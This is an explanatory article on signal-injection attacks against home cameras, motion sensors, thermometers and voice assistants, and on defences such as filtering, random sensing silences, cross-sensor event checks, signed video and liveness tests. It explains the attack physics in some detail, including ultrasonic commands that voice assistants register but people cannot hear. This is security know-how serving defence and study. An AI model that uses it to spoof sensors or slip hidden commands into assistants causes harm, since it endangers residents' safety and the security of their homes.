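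Inside a camera, the image sensor sends the picture to a processor line by line over a short connection. Each pixel records one colour, and the rows alternate between blue-green and green-red. If a strong radio signal corrupts a line, the receiver may discard it and put the next line in its place. The processor then assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow, producing a purple band that continues down the picture until another lost line restores the order.

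Owners of phones and hobbyist cameras had complained about such purple bands for years. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) traced the bands to this cause and learned to produce them on purpose, controlling where they began, how wide they were and how many appeared. The attack worked on all eight camera systems they tried, five of them sealed consumer products.

One of the five was the Xiaomi Dafang, an internet-connected home camera. The researchers pointed it at a monitor showing 100 photographs and injected one band into each picture. Two face detectors made an error in about 84% of the pictures, the highest rate among the three cameras in that test. The interference affected the Dafang from at most 3.2 cm away. The 30 cm range in the paper's abstract was for a bare camera module attached to a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and required a directional antenna.

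The success rate also favors the attacker, because a picture counted as a success if the detector lost or gained any face, and some pictures showed several people. With the Dafang, faces disappeared in 67% to 70% of pictures and extra ones appeared in 14% to 17%. A burglar alone on a porch would need the detector to miss one particular face, frame after frame.

The main experiments used a laboratory signal generator and amplifier, but the team also built a battery-powered version for under $40. It was less than 15 cm long, and they could trigger it over Bluetooth. It worked in a car when they stuck it to the back of a dashboard camera. Someone who can attach the device to a home camera could also cover the lens with tape, but the camera would then look tampered with, whereas with the device it looks normal until the attacker switches the device on.

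Radio waves weaken quickly with distance and a metal case blocks them, which limits attacks of this kind. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sent the signal through the building's wiring instead. The sockets in a house are connected by a ground wire, which is there for safety. A signal on that wire radiates into the camera's signal cable where the two run side by side. In a perfectly symmetrical circuit, the disturbance would affect both conductors equally and cancel out, but real circuits are slightly uneven, so part of it remains as a false picture signal. The camera's voltage regulator doesn't remove it, because the regulator responds to changes in voltage between the live and ground wires, and there are none. An attacker could reach the ground wire through an outdoor socket, which American homes typically have at the front and back.

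The researchers tested eight wired surveillance cameras from five brands while someone walked into the room. Stripes in the picture made the object detector miss the person in every frame from six of the cameras. A Panasonic model, whose noise reduction weakened the stripes, was the hardest to fool. Lengthening the wiring from half a metre to 15 metres hardly changed how well the attack worked against one camera's face detection.

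For ethical reasons, the team injected signals into a model of household wiring, with circuit breakers, several sockets and a battery-backed supply, rather than into a live power grid. The cameras were analogue and sent the picture along a cable as a continuously varying voltage. The result applies best to older wired systems, because a typical Wi-Fi camera converts the picture to numbers inside its case, which leaves much less exposed wire.

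| Attack | Carrier | Camera | Distance | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poltergeist* | Ultrasound | Phone in a car | About 10 cm | Object hidden in 98.3% of frames |
| *GlitchHiker* | Radio waves | Xiaomi Dafang home camera | At most 3.2 cm | Face lost or added in about 84% of pictures |
| *PowerRadio* | Ground wiring | Eight analogue surveillance cameras | Up to 15 m of wire, tested on one camera | Person missed in 75.5% to 100% of frames, face missed in 59.7% to 99.0% |

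The distances can't be used to rank the attacks by danger. In *SoK*, a review of more than 80 papers on electromagnetic attacks and defences, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) consider it nearly impossible to compare reported distances across studies, because each team uses different equipment and set-ups. Even for a single camera, the result depends on the signal's power and frequency. According to *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), an attacker gets the most energy into a circuit by matching the circuit's resonant frequency. That frequency varies between products, so an attacker would normally practise on the same model first. Researchers have begun work on countermeasures, including *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026).

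### Replayed video and false faces

An attacker can also replace a sensor's output without tampering with the sensor itself. For example, replaying earlier footage can make the owner's phone show an empty hallway while someone is walking through it.

An attacker can fool a camera by holding a screen or photograph in front of the lens, but the picture has to match the scene's light and angle, and the attacker has to reach the camera without appearing in the footage. Replacing the video stream avoids those problems but requires control of the camera or its network connection. At the Black Hat security conference in 2013, the researcher Craig Heffner used software flaws to freeze a network camera on a still picture. Encryption between a camera and its server stops a stranger on the network from swapping the video, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the camera, because the camera then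 encrypts the false footage.

False inputs can also fool face unlock and give an attacker access. To pass as someone else, the attacker needs a convincing fake face or a fake camera that the device accepts as real.

Windows Hello, Microsoft's face sign-in for Windows computers, recognizes faces from infrared images. A photograph on a phone doesn't work because the screen gives off almost no infrared light. In 2017 the German security company SySS got past some versions with a printed infrared photograph of the owner. Newer versions with an additional anti-spoofing setting resisted the attack.

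In July 2021 the security company CyberArk disclosed a way to fool Windows face recognition. Its researcher Omer Tsarfati plugged in a USB device that identified itself as a camera and supplied an infrared picture of the account's owner, with a black frame in place of the ordinary colour picture. Windows accepted the face because it trusted any suitable camera connected to the computer. The attacker needed physical access to the computer and an infrared picture of the owner. Microsoft issued a fix the same month.

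The finding concerned a computer and applies only partly to door locks. A visitor cannot plug a false camera into a lock whose own camera is sealed inside the case, but a printed infrared picture could still fool the lock if it checks poorly for a live face. Attacks on the camera's picture data can also affect such products. The eight systems in the *GlitchHiker* tests included a Baidu access-control unit that uses face detection, and the interference disrupted it from up to 1.5 cm away. Spoiling a lock's picture would usually keep an authorized person out, though, rather than let an intruder in.

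### How a fast vibration becomes a slow movement

Aliasing, the effect that makes a 15,000-hertz tone appear as a 1,000-hertz one in a microphone's output, lets an attacker precisely control a motion sensor. Suppose an accelerometer takes 400 readings a second while sound shakes its weight 2,805 times a second. Between readings, the weight completes 2,805 ÷ 400 = 7.0125 vibrations. The seven whole vibrations return the weight to where it was, so only the extra 0.0125 affects the readings. At each reading, the weight is therefore slightly further through its cycle. After 400 readings these advances add up to 400 × 0.0125 = 5 cycles, and the chip reports a smooth movement at 5 hertz.

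In general, the false frequency is

f_false = |f − m · f_s|

where f is the true frequency, f_s is the number of readings per second and m is the whole number that makes the result smallest. Here m is 7, and 2,805 − 2,800 = 5. At 2,800 hertz exactly, every reading catches the weight at the same point in its swing, so a chip lying still reports a constant push, as though someone had tilted it. At 2,802 hertz it reports two movements a second, about the rhythm of a person walking. By varying the strength of the sound, the attacker can shape the curve further.

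A filter in an accelerometer should remove the fast vibrations caused by sound before the chip takes its readings. In *WALNUT*, a 2017 University of Michigan study, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues found flaws in accelerometer circuits that let these vibrations through. Earlier researchers had used sound to disable gyroscopes, but Trippel's team wanted to control what the sensor reported.

In their best-known demonstration, the researchers added tones to a music video. When a Samsung Galaxy S5 played it, the phone's accelerometer produced a signal that spelled "WALNUT", according to Electronics360's *MEMS Accelerometers May Be Vulnerable To Sound Wave Attacks* (2017). They used a similar method to make a Fitbit fitness tracker count false steps. Tom's Hardware's *'Walnut' Attack Uses Sound To Trick Sensors* reports that sound also disrupted the steering of a toy car controlled through a Samsung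 phone's accelerometer.

The video matters more than the false steps because the attacker doesn't have to be nearby. The phone's own loudspeaker plays the sound millimetres from the sensor, so the attacker only has to persuade someone to press play. Most other forms of signal injection require a person or device close to the target.

In *Acoustic Attack Against Accelerometers*, the security specialist Schneier (2017) wrote that the flaw described in the study mattered little for a Fitbit, but that such flaws would become critical once connected devices made and acted on decisions automatically. Many home devices now do this. Whether a false movement reading causes harm depends on what else the device checks. A vibration sensor that only sends a phone alert would worry its owner, while one that triggers an automation rule could switch something on.

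Electrical signals can exploit aliasing too. In the tests for *PowerRadio*, a signal on the ground connection made an accelerometer read 2 g, twice the pull of gravity, when it should have read zero.

### Thermometers, alarms and robot vacuums

Many temperature sensors produce a tiny voltage that changes slowly, and an amplifier enlarges it before the device turns it into a number. Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat*, attacked this stage with electromagnetic waves. If the amplifier were perfect, the added wave would swing equally above and below the true value, and a filter would average it away. A real amplifier distorts slightly, so its output for an input x is closer to

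y = ax + bx²

If the injected wave is x = A sin(ωt), the linear term averages to zero but the squared term averages to bA²/2. This effect, called rectification, adds a steady false voltage that a filter cannot remove because the true temperature signal is also steady. The false voltage grows with the square of the wave's amplitude, so an attacker can adjust the false temperature by turning the power up or down.

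A common type of thermocouple, a sensor made from two joined metals, produces only about 41 millionths of a volt for each degree Celsius, so a false 410 millionths of a volt shifts the reading by about 10 degrees. Researchers have made one thermocouple's display show −1,409 °F, which is 527 degrees Celsius below absolute zero, so its software evidently did not reject impossible temperatures.

*Trick or Heat* covers critical equipment, such as systems that keep patients warm and alarms that watch for dangerous temperatures. *Attacks on analog sensors in OT*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), discusses the flaw in industrial sensors, which it describes as having no specific security measures of their own. Neither shows that a home thermostat would fail. One with a long wire between its sensor and amplifier could be vulnerable, but one with both on a single chip has much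 less wiring to pick up radio waves. Anyone who can reach a home thermostat can fool it more easily with a hair dryer.

Most home alarm sensors are similarly easy to mislead through the channel they are supposed to use:

- A typical door sensor has a magnet on the door and a switch on the frame. A second magnet held near the switch can keep it closed while the door opens.
- Many smoke alarms shine a light into a small chamber and respond when particles scatter it, so steam or dust can set them off without any fire.
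- Passive infrared motion sensors look for changes in heat across a room. A moving warm object can trigger one, and a sheet of glass hides a person from it because glass blocks that kind of infrared light.

Injected electrical signals can also trigger some of these components. Jiang and colleagues tested 17 common sensors in their PowerRadio work. A motion module and a vibration switch both changed from "nothing" to "detected", a water sensor read 13.3% too high, and a distance sensor's reading fell from 153 to zero. These tests were less like real homes than the camera tests, because the researchers ran most of the sensors from a small development board and applied the signal to the board's ground connection. The paper lists the motion module as a motion sensor in one place and a distance sensor in another, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary infrared motion detectors.

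False alarms can help a burglar, because an owner whose alarm goes off three times in one night may switch it off.

Many robot vacuums carry a lidar, which measures distance with a laser, and infrared sensors underneath that detect the floor so that the robot doesn't drive off a staircase. A very dark rug reflects so little infrared that some robots treat it as a drop. Panoff and colleagues describe attacks on the larger lidars made for vehicles. Petit's team fired laser pulses at a lidar, using the lidar's own wavelength, and created false walls 40 to 70 metres away. Another team, led by Shin, added up to ten false points at positions of their choice and could also blind the lidar to an area of up to one square metre. A similar attack might confuse a vacuum, though most people in the room could get the same effect by moving a chair, and these experiments didn't test one.

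### Laboratory results and real crimes

The signal injection results described here come from researchers testing equipment they controlled, including the phone and dashboard camera in cars. Jiang and colleagues write in their 2026 review that reported and suspected electromagnetic attacks have grown rapidly, but the attacks they analyse come from research papers. None of this work documents a burglar using signal injection against a home camera or sensor.

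Household and other consumer devices are the most common targets in the papers covered by one review, largely because researchers can easily obtain them and take them apart, according to the review. The count therefore doesn't show that homes are more vulnerable than factories or hospitals. Most of the attacks require physical access or a position close to the target, and many still use bulky laboratory equipment. The review found little evidence that better amplifiers and antennas would increase the range, as researchers often suggest. Attacks that use magnetic fields have reached about 15 cm, and some that use radio waves have reached more than 6 metres.

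The review also separates attacks that disrupt a device from those that control it. An attacker can disrupt a device with a signal of roughly the right frequency, but controlling it requires matching its internal timing, usually after studying an identical unit. Controlled attacks have still worked on home products. One in the review acts on the motor of a smart lock through magnetic coupling, which works only at close range. Because this attack bypasses the sensor, even perfect checks on the sensor's readings would not stop it.

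Criminal or hostile use is easier to find where the attacker interferes with a radio link. Panoff and colleagues report that false or jammed GPS signals are believed to have caused several ship collisions. In 2024, police in Edina, Minnesota, said they suspected burglars of using Wi-Fi jammers to knock out home cameras. Such jammers cut a camera's connection to the router but don't make its readings false.

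## How cameras and sensors can detect or resist spoofing

A sensor cannot confirm where the light, heat or movement it detects came from. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, by Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, describes this as a fundamental limit, because nothing can authenticate the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical one. Manufacturers can instead block false signals, test whether a signal responds as a real one would, compare it with other sensors' readings, or verify which device sent it.

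### Blocking the signal

Makers can shield a sensor from signals it does not need to measure. Panoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which an enclosure of nickel microfibres reduced the effect of high-frequency noise on motion chips by almost 90%. Foam also helps, but it traps heat, and a product may have to be larger to hold enough of it. Better mounting is cheaper. After researchers showed that sound could control accelerometers, one chip maker advised customers to fix circuit boards more firmly near the sensor, so that the boards would vibrate only above the chip's resonant frequency.

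An electrical filter removes frequencies that the sensor should never produce. A simple one-stage filter with a cutoff frequency f_c lets through this fraction of a tone at frequency f:

1 / √(1 + (f/f_c)²)

A first-order low-pass filter with a cutoff of 100 hertz lets through about 3.6% of the amplitude of a 2,805-hertz tone, and two in series let through about 0.13%. The filter has to come before the analog-to-digital converter and any amplifier that distorts, because it cannot undo aliasing or rectification.

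Most electronic products already contain shields and filters, because electromagnetic compatibility rules require makers to limit interference. Those rules address accidental interference, and according to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, earlier studies successfully attacked compliant equipment.

An optical filter over a lidar's receiver can block sunlight and light from most lamps by passing only the lidar's own wavelength, but an attacker can buy a laser of that wavelength, which the filter would let through.

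Taking readings at random times makes a sensor harder to control, even though the false signal still reaches it. In the earlier accelerometer example, a 2,805-hertz sound appeared as a smooth 5-hertz movement. If the chip delays each reading by a random amount of up to 0.36 milliseconds, the length of one vibration, each reading catches the weight at a random point in its swing, and the smooth false movement becomes noise that averages to zero. A real 5-hertz movement advances by less than one degree of its cycle in that time, so the delays hardly affect it. The attacker can still drown out real movement with noise, but can no longer choose what the chip reports. Panoff and colleagues note that random timing helps only against attacks that depend on predicting when the sensor takes a reading. It doesn't help against a steady false signal, such as a heater beside a thermometer.

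### Random silences

Some sensors emit a signal and measure what comes back, as a lidar or an ultrasonic distance sensor does. Such a sensor can test its surroundings by going quiet. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, describe an extended version of PyCRA, a method that they first presented in 2015. The sensor multiplies its normal output A(t) by a random switch u(t), which is either 1 or 0:

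B(t) = u(t) · A(t)

When the control signal u(t) drops to 0, the emitter stops and the true echo should disappear. Any signal the receiver still picks up came from another source.

A careful attacker will watch for the silence and stop transmitting too. PyCRA relies on the fact that the attacker's equipment needs some time to fall silent. The sensor's own electronics are also slow to settle, so the software predicts how a genuine signal would fade, ŷ(t), and subtracts it from the measurement, y(t). It then averages the squared difference over the silence:

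g = (1/T) · Σ (y − ŷ)²

If g passes a threshold, the sensor reports an attack. In one example, the sensor's signal took about 35 milliseconds to fade and the attacker's took 2 milliseconds, but the method still detected the leftover signal.

Shoukry and colleagues tested this on a magnetic sensor that measures how fast a car's wheel turns. In more than 30 experiments at 10,000 readings a second, the method reliably detected an attacker whose signal lingered for 500 to 700 microseconds (millionths of a second). At 30,000 readings a second, it needed the signal to linger for only 100 to 200 microseconds. In their survey, coils powerful enough for the attack took much longer than 200 microseconds to stop emitting a signal.

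The extended version also makes it harder for the attacker to tell when a silence has ended. The emitter comes back at reduced strength, close to the background noise, before returning to full power. Cutting the strength by a factor of β multiplies the attacker's delay in noticing by β², so halving the strength quadruples the delay. Mistakes also become more likely over repeated tests. If the attacker has a 1% chance of transmitting at the wrong moment in each test, the chance of doing so at least once in 500 tests is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

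Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, built PyCRA's checks into a medical drop counter, which uses a sensor to count drops of fluid, and bypassed them completely with a cheap microcontroller and a couple of crude electrical parts. A reading report on *Sampling Race* explains that PyCRA's only secret is the timing of its silences, so an attacker who reacts faster than the sensor can notice will escape detection. At 10,000 readings a second, the sensor is blind for 100 microseconds between readings. An attacker's large coil cannot fall silent in that time, but a light-emitting diode can go dark in less than one microsecond. PyCRA's timing check therefore protects magnetic sensors much better than optical ones. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing of such sensors existed at the time.

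In a home, the method could work for a robot vacuum's lidar, a radar presence sensor or an infrared depth camera. It cannot work for a thermostat or a microphone because they emit no signal. A camera with its own night lamp could pulse the lamp at random and check that the scene brightens, though the test would be unreliable on a bright porch.

### Covered pixels in a camera

Many image sensors already have some pixels under an opaque layer, so an attacker outside the camera cannot light them up. The processor uses these pixels to work out what black should look like. Interference with the picture data disturbs them too, so *Lightweight Detection* (2026) proposes raising an alarm when their values vary more than usual.

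If r rows of the picture are affected and the attack adds δ to a covered pixel in each, the chance of escaping detection is

N(θ − δ)^r

where θ is the alarm threshold and N(x) is the probability that ordinary noise stays at or below x. An attacker with a 90% chance of getting one row past the check has about a 3 in 100,000 chance with 100 rows, provided that the rows behave independently.

The researchers tested four image sensors with a transmitter, usually 5 cm away. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally common, ranged from 0.9% to 4.2%. The check took 0.000135 seconds per picture on a Raspberry Pi. Commercial sensors seldom let outsiders read their covered pixels, so the team imitated those pixels by putting opaque material over ordinary ones. A manufacturer would have to build the check into the camera's own software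 or open access to the covered pixels' values.

One of the sensors had an error rate of 2.7%, which is too high for a camera to act on a single picture. At 30 pictures a second, it would produce about 70,000 false alarms a day. The researchers suggest combining several pictures, and calculate that the probability of 30 consecutive errors is about 10⁻⁴⁷. That figure assumes that errors in consecutive pictures are independent, which is doubtful because the pictures share the same temperature, electronics and interference. Combining pictures should still help, but probably much less than calculated. The covered pixels also can't detect a printed patch, a blinding lamp or an ultrasonic blur, because none of these disturbs the picture data.

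### How one event leaves several traces

A cross-sensor check compares a reported event with what other sensors should have registered if it were real. For example, a closing door changes the light reaching a nearby light sensor as it moves. When it meets its frame, it changes the air pressure, makes a noise and shakes the wall, which a pressure sensor, a microphone and an accelerometer can register. The door uses no electricity, so a power meter will show little change. Switching on a light clearly changes the light level and power use but causes little vibration. If a contact sensor reports that the door has closed and the other sensors register none of the expected effects, the report is probably false.

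Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes*, built a system called Peeves that learns these traces automatically. They put 48 sensors in an office that four people used normally for two weeks, and recorded 2,773 events of 22 types, including events involving doors, windows, a fridge, lights, a fan, a radiator and a doorbell.

For each event, Peeves chooses the stretch of time in which each sensor is most informative. For the closing door, the useful light readings came mostly before the contact sensor's report and the useful vibration readings in the four seconds after it. The system subtracts the average of the preceding readings, so that a slow change such as the weather does not matter, and calculates the minimum, maximum, mean, sum and spread of what remains. It keeps only the most informative of these measures, which it scores by

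(H(event) − H(event | measure)) / H(event)

H is entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. The score is the share of the uncertainty about whether the event happened that a measure removes. For the closing door, the best sound, light and vibration sensors each scored 99% or 100%, and the best power meter scored 35%. Power meters were more useful for detecting when somebody switched the ceiling light on or off, because every meter in the room registered a voltage spike. A classifier then combines the measures to decide whether the event happened.

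Birnbach and colleagues used the first day's data to choose the measures, then split the rest evenly between training and testing. They counted a false alarm when Peeves rejected a real event, and a detection when it rejected a false report sent at a random moment. For nine of the 22 event types, Peeves raised no false alarms and missed no false reports. With the threshold set to detect 99.9% of false reports, 15 types had no false alarms, although another column of the same results shows detection slightly below 99.9% for three of them.

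The other seven types were less successful:

| Event | Real events in the test | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Radiator turned off | 21 | 21 |
| Doorbell used | 27 | 15 |
| Window closed | 24 | 8 |
| Window shade raised | 33 | 5 |
| Window shade lowered | 32 | 4 |
| Window opened | 24 | 1 |
| Radiator turned on | 19 | 1 |

These add up to 55 false alarms in 1,373 events, or 4%. Birnbach and colleagues attribute most of the errors to events that differed from those in training, such as a window opened only an inch. A radiator cools slowly after it is turned off, so it probably leaves no sharp trace for the system to learn.

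An attacker who can read every sensor has a better chance than one who guesses, because they can wait until the room resembles the event. With the threshold loosened to 99% detection, such an attacker could falsely report a closed fridge with a 56% success rate after a typical wait of about eight minutes. Waiting helped much less for most events, because the sensor traces come after the event and the attacker has to send the report before seeing them.

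Peeves assumes that the attacker controls the device making the report but not the sensors that check it. It also checks only reported events, so it would miss a door opening if a burglar held the contact switch closed with a magnet. Its sequel, *Haunted house* (2022), added detection of suppressed events like this one, and for 11 event types it detected most of them without false alarms. It also showed that an attacker who alters the checking sensors' data can defeat a single classifier, and proposed combining separate judgements based on different sensors instead.

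Combining sensors helps against spoofing only while enough of them give correct readings. Lupu, in *Can we trust cyber-physical systems?*, describes a hospital example in which an attacker who took over three bedside sensors hid every event that had put the patient at risk. Panoff and colleagues describe a filter that tolerates up to p/2 − 1 wrong readings out of p, so it can correct four out of ten. They also warn that identical sensors share the same weaknesses, so one sound or radio signal may cause false readings in all of them.

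### Toasters, televisions and moved sensors

An attacker can spoof an event when a different, real event produces the same sensor reading. Ozmen, Song and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification*, used this against Peeves and a similar system, HAWatcher, in a studio flat and a patient's room with 12 controllable devices and 16 sensors between them. In the studio, a toaster switching off and a door unlocking both triggered the same sound sensor, which could detect only that there was a sound. An attacker could therefore wait for the toaster to switch off and then falsely report that the door had been unlocked.

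Such tricks could exploit 67% of the event patterns that Peeves had learned and 75% of HAWatcher's. Other attacks hide an event. If an air conditioner and an oven run together, for example, the room's temperature may not change enough to reveal either.

Ozmen and colleagues first trained the systems to recognize combinations of events, which stopped 40% of the attacks against Peeves and 64% of those against HAWatcher. Moving two sensors in each home stopped the rest. A sensor at the right distance from the lock still picked up the toaster if it was on the wrong side. A household would have to repeat this work whenever it bought a noisy appliance or moved the furniture. The patterns can also drift as seasons change and devices age, so the system needs retraining.

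A language model might recognise an implausible situation without learning each room. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 records of device states, some from real homes and some that GPT-5 generated. The researchers created the abnormal cases by editing normal ones, for example switching on the heating and cooling together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 66.1% of the problems visible at a single moment and 57.8% of the problems that required following events over time. Newer models have replaced it and may do better. But the test contained device faults and user mistakes as well as possible attacks, and an attacker would try to make a false report look normal.

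### The arithmetic of false alarms

A home that produces 200 events a day produces 73,000 a year. If a checker wrongly rejects 0.1% of real events, it raises about 73 false alarms a year, or one every five days, perhaps without any attack occurring. The office in the Peeves experiment averaged 198 events a day, so 200 is realistic for a well-equipped building.

Suppose one attack happens during the year and the checker catches it. The owner then receives 74 alarms, only one of them real, so each has a 1.4% chance of being genuine. Making the checker more sensitive would hardly raise that chance, because it already catches the only attack, so the only useful change is to reduce false alarms. After the first few dozen false alarms, the owner will probably ignore the real one too.

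At 200 events a day, Peeves's overall false-alarm rate of 4% would mean eight false alarms a day. The 15 event types with no false alarms look much better, but the test included only 1,193 of these events. If their actual false-alarm rate were 0.25%, or about 180 false alarms a year, a test of that size would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 events without a false alarm.

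A maker can reduce false alarms by checking only events with serious consequences. If ten events a day involve a lock or the burglar alarm, the same 0.1% error rate gives between three and four false alarms a year. Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm also helps, but only if they fail for different reasons. A second microphone doesn't help if both miss the sound of a quietly closed door. Some burglar alarms already use motion detectors that respond only when an infrared sensor and a microwave sensor both register movement.

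### What a signature proves

Digital signatures deal with a different problem, which is whether a recording or reading is the one that a particular device produced. The camera holds a private key, a secret number that ideally never leaves a protected chip. To sign a video v, it calculates a short fingerprint called a hash, H(v), which changes completely if anybody alters the file. It then combines the hash with the private key:

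s = Sign(private key, H(v))

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature s against the file. If the check succeeds, the file has not changed since it was signed, and whoever signed it had the private key. A certificate from the maker can also link the key to a particular camera.

The signature can't reveal tampering that happens before the camera signs the video. If a burglar holds a screen in front of the lens that shows an empty porch, the camera signs a recording of the screen. If radio interference corrupts the picture between the image sensor and the processor, the camera signs the corrupted picture. A signature also doesn't prove that the video is recent, since an old clip's signature stays valid. The owner's phone can prevent replay by sending a random number that the camera must include in the next signed segment. Each segment can also include the hash of the one before,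 so that removing a segment breaks the chain and reveals the missing footage.

C2PA, a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, defines a signed record that accompanies a media file. The record lists statements about the file, such as which device made it and what edits followed, and includes a hash that ties the record to the content. The standard does not establish whether those statements are true, so viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

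Where the video is signed also matters. Axis Communications, which makes professional surveillance cameras, signs video inside the camera. Amazon's Ring, whose cameras are common in homes, has added a C2PA-based seal to clips since December 2025, but only when the owner downloads them from its servers. An insurer can use the seal to check that nobody has edited the clip since the download, but not that the camera sent the right pictures.

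Device attestation uses cryptographic signatures to verify a product's identity. In Matter, a smart home standard that Apple, Google, Amazon and others support, each device leaves the factory with its own key and a certificate. When someone adds the device to a home, the controller sends it a random number, which the device signs. The controller also checks that the certificate comes from an approved issuer. This should stop many of what Ozmen and colleagues call phantom devices, which are programs that imitate a real product using stolen credentials. Attestation doesn't detect false readings from a genuine device, such as a thermometer heated with a hair dryer.

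### Testing for a live face

Face recognition compares a face with a stored one, so a good photograph can match very well. Liveness detection tests whether the face belongs to a person who is present rather than to a picture, video or mask. Some systems ask the visitor to blink or turn their head, which defeats a photograph but not necessarily a video. Others check for depth or for the way skin reflects infrared light. Apple's Face ID projects a pattern of infrared dots to measure the face's shape. It also randomizes the order of its captures, which makes a prepared recording harder to use because an attacker can't predict the sequence.

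The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how laboratories should test such systems. It uses two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of fake faces that the system accepts as live. Laboratories calculate it separately for each kind of fake, so that a good result against paper photographs cannot hide a poor one against masks.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of real people whom the system rejects as fakes.

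The standard defines the measurements but does not set a pass mark. Android's rules for phones do set limits, allowing the strongest class of face or fingerprint unlock to accept at most 7% of spoofing attempts and the middle class at most 20%. At 7%, an attacker with five tries would succeed about 30% of the time if the tries were independent. In practice, a good mask may work nearly every time and a poor one never, so limiting attempts protects better against some fakes than others.

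Even if a system rejects a fake all 150 times a laboratory presents it, the true acceptance rate for that fake could be as high as 2%. Wrongly rejecting real users matters more in daily use. If four residents each use a face lock four times a day and it rejects 3% of real faces, one of them has to try again about every second day. A maker who loosens the threshold to avoid complaints also lets in more fakes.

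These tests involve fakes in front of the lens, so they don't cover attacks that feed false pictures directly to the software, as CyberArk's attack on Windows did. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers these attacks. A maker can prevent many of them by having the processor authenticate the camera.

### What a device should do when it is unsure

Every check leaves some doubtful cases, and the right response depends on which mistake would cost more. Let p be the probability that an event is real, C_act the cost of acting on a false one and C_ignore the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting is better when

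p > C_act / (C_act + C_ignore)

If opening the door to an impostor is 1,000 times as bad as making a resident use a key, a smart lock should open only if the probability that the person is a resident exceeds 99.9%. A smoke alarm should have a much lower threshold because missing a fire is worse than a false alarm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the siren should sound whenever the probability of a fire exceeds 0.1%.

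The same sensor report can justify one action and not another. Ozmen and colleagues describe a rule that unlocks the door when the fire alarm sounds. An attacker could fake the alarm to unlock the door, or suppress a real alarm so that the door stays locked during a fire. A safer design would sound the siren and alert the residents even when the alarm is doubtful, but would unlock the street door only after a second sign of fire.

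Engineers call a lock fail-safe if it opens when it loses power and fail-secure if it stays locked. Many battery-powered home locks do neither, because the motor needs power to move the bolt, so the bolt stays where it was. Residents need an inside handle or knob that works without electricity, so that the lock can refuse every doubtful command from outside without trapping them, which could be fatal.

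Other devices need different fallbacks. If a heating system's thermometer readings seem unreliable, it can follow a modest fixed schedule, which prevents both frozen pipes and overheating. A camera that detects interference should tell the owner that it cannot see, instead of reporting that nobody is there. But attackers can trigger these fallbacks on purpose by making a device's readings seem unreliable.

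The table sets out what each defence can do and how far makers have brought it into homes.

| Defence | Attacks it stops | Cost | On sale in home products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shields, filters and damping | Weak radio, sound or light signals outside the sensor's normal range | Parts, space and sometimes trapped heat | Yes, mainly against accidental interference |
| Randomised sampling | Precise control of readings through aliasing, but not jamming | Small change to the chip or its software | No known home product |
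| Random silences | Slow spoofers of sensors that emit a signal | Brief gaps in sensing and an accurate model of the sensor | No known home product |
| Covered-pixel check | Radio interference with the picture data | Little computing, but needs the sensor maker's help | Research stage |
| Cross-sensor checks | False reports that leave no matching physical trace | Several sensors, training, careful placement and false alarms | Simple pairs in burglar alarms; learned systems are at the research stage |
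| Signed video and C2PA | Editing after the signing | Key management and a protected chip | Yes, for downloaded Ring clips; signing inside the camera is mainly professional |
| Device attestation | Imitation devices without a genuine key | Factory keys and certificates | Yes, in Matter products |
| Face liveness detection | Photographs, and in better systems videos and masks | Extra sensors and occasional rejection of residents | Yes, in some face-recognition locks |

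## How ultrasound, lasers and interference carry commands into microphones

Signal injection works on microphones as well as on thermometers and motion chips. Researchers have used ultrasound, laser light and magnetic fields to send voice assistants commands that people nearby did not hear.

### Speech that first exists inside the device

People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 hertz (20 kHz), and ultrasound is sound above that limit. The low-pass filter in a voice assistant's hardware should remove ultrasound, but the signal passes through the microphone and usually an amplifier before it gets to the filter, and neither responds in exact proportion to the sound. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, modelled the output as

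s_out(t) = A · s_in(t) + B · s_in²(t)

where s_in is the incoming sound, A is the normal gain and B is the strength of a small distortion. The kind of squared term that added a steady false voltage to thermocouple readings can also add a voice.

Suppose an attacker wants the device to register a 1 kHz tone. They play a 25 kHz tone, called the carrier, and make it louder and softer 1,000 times a second:

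s_in(t) = [1 + cos(2π · 1,000t)] · cos(2π · 25,000t)

This is mathematically the same as three steady tones, one of 25 kHz at full strength and two of 24 and 26 kHz at half strength. The air contains no 1 kHz tone, so nobody hears one. Inside the microphone, the first term of the model passes the three tones on unchanged, and the filter later removes them. The squared term multiplies the tones by each other, and multiplying two tones produces new ones at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. The sums lie between 48 and 52 kHz, so the filter removes them too. The differences are 25 − 24 = 1 kHz, 26 − 25 = 1 kHz and 26 − 24 = 2 kHz, which leaves

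B · [¾ + cos(2π · 1,000t) + ¼ cos(2π · 2,000t)]

The constant ¾ makes no sound. The device registers a 1 kHz tone and a weaker one at 2 kHz, and the filter lets both through because they are at ordinary speech frequencies. If a voice v(t) replaces the tone, the result is B · [½ + v(t) + ½v²(t)], so the recogniser receives the command plus a distorted copy of it.

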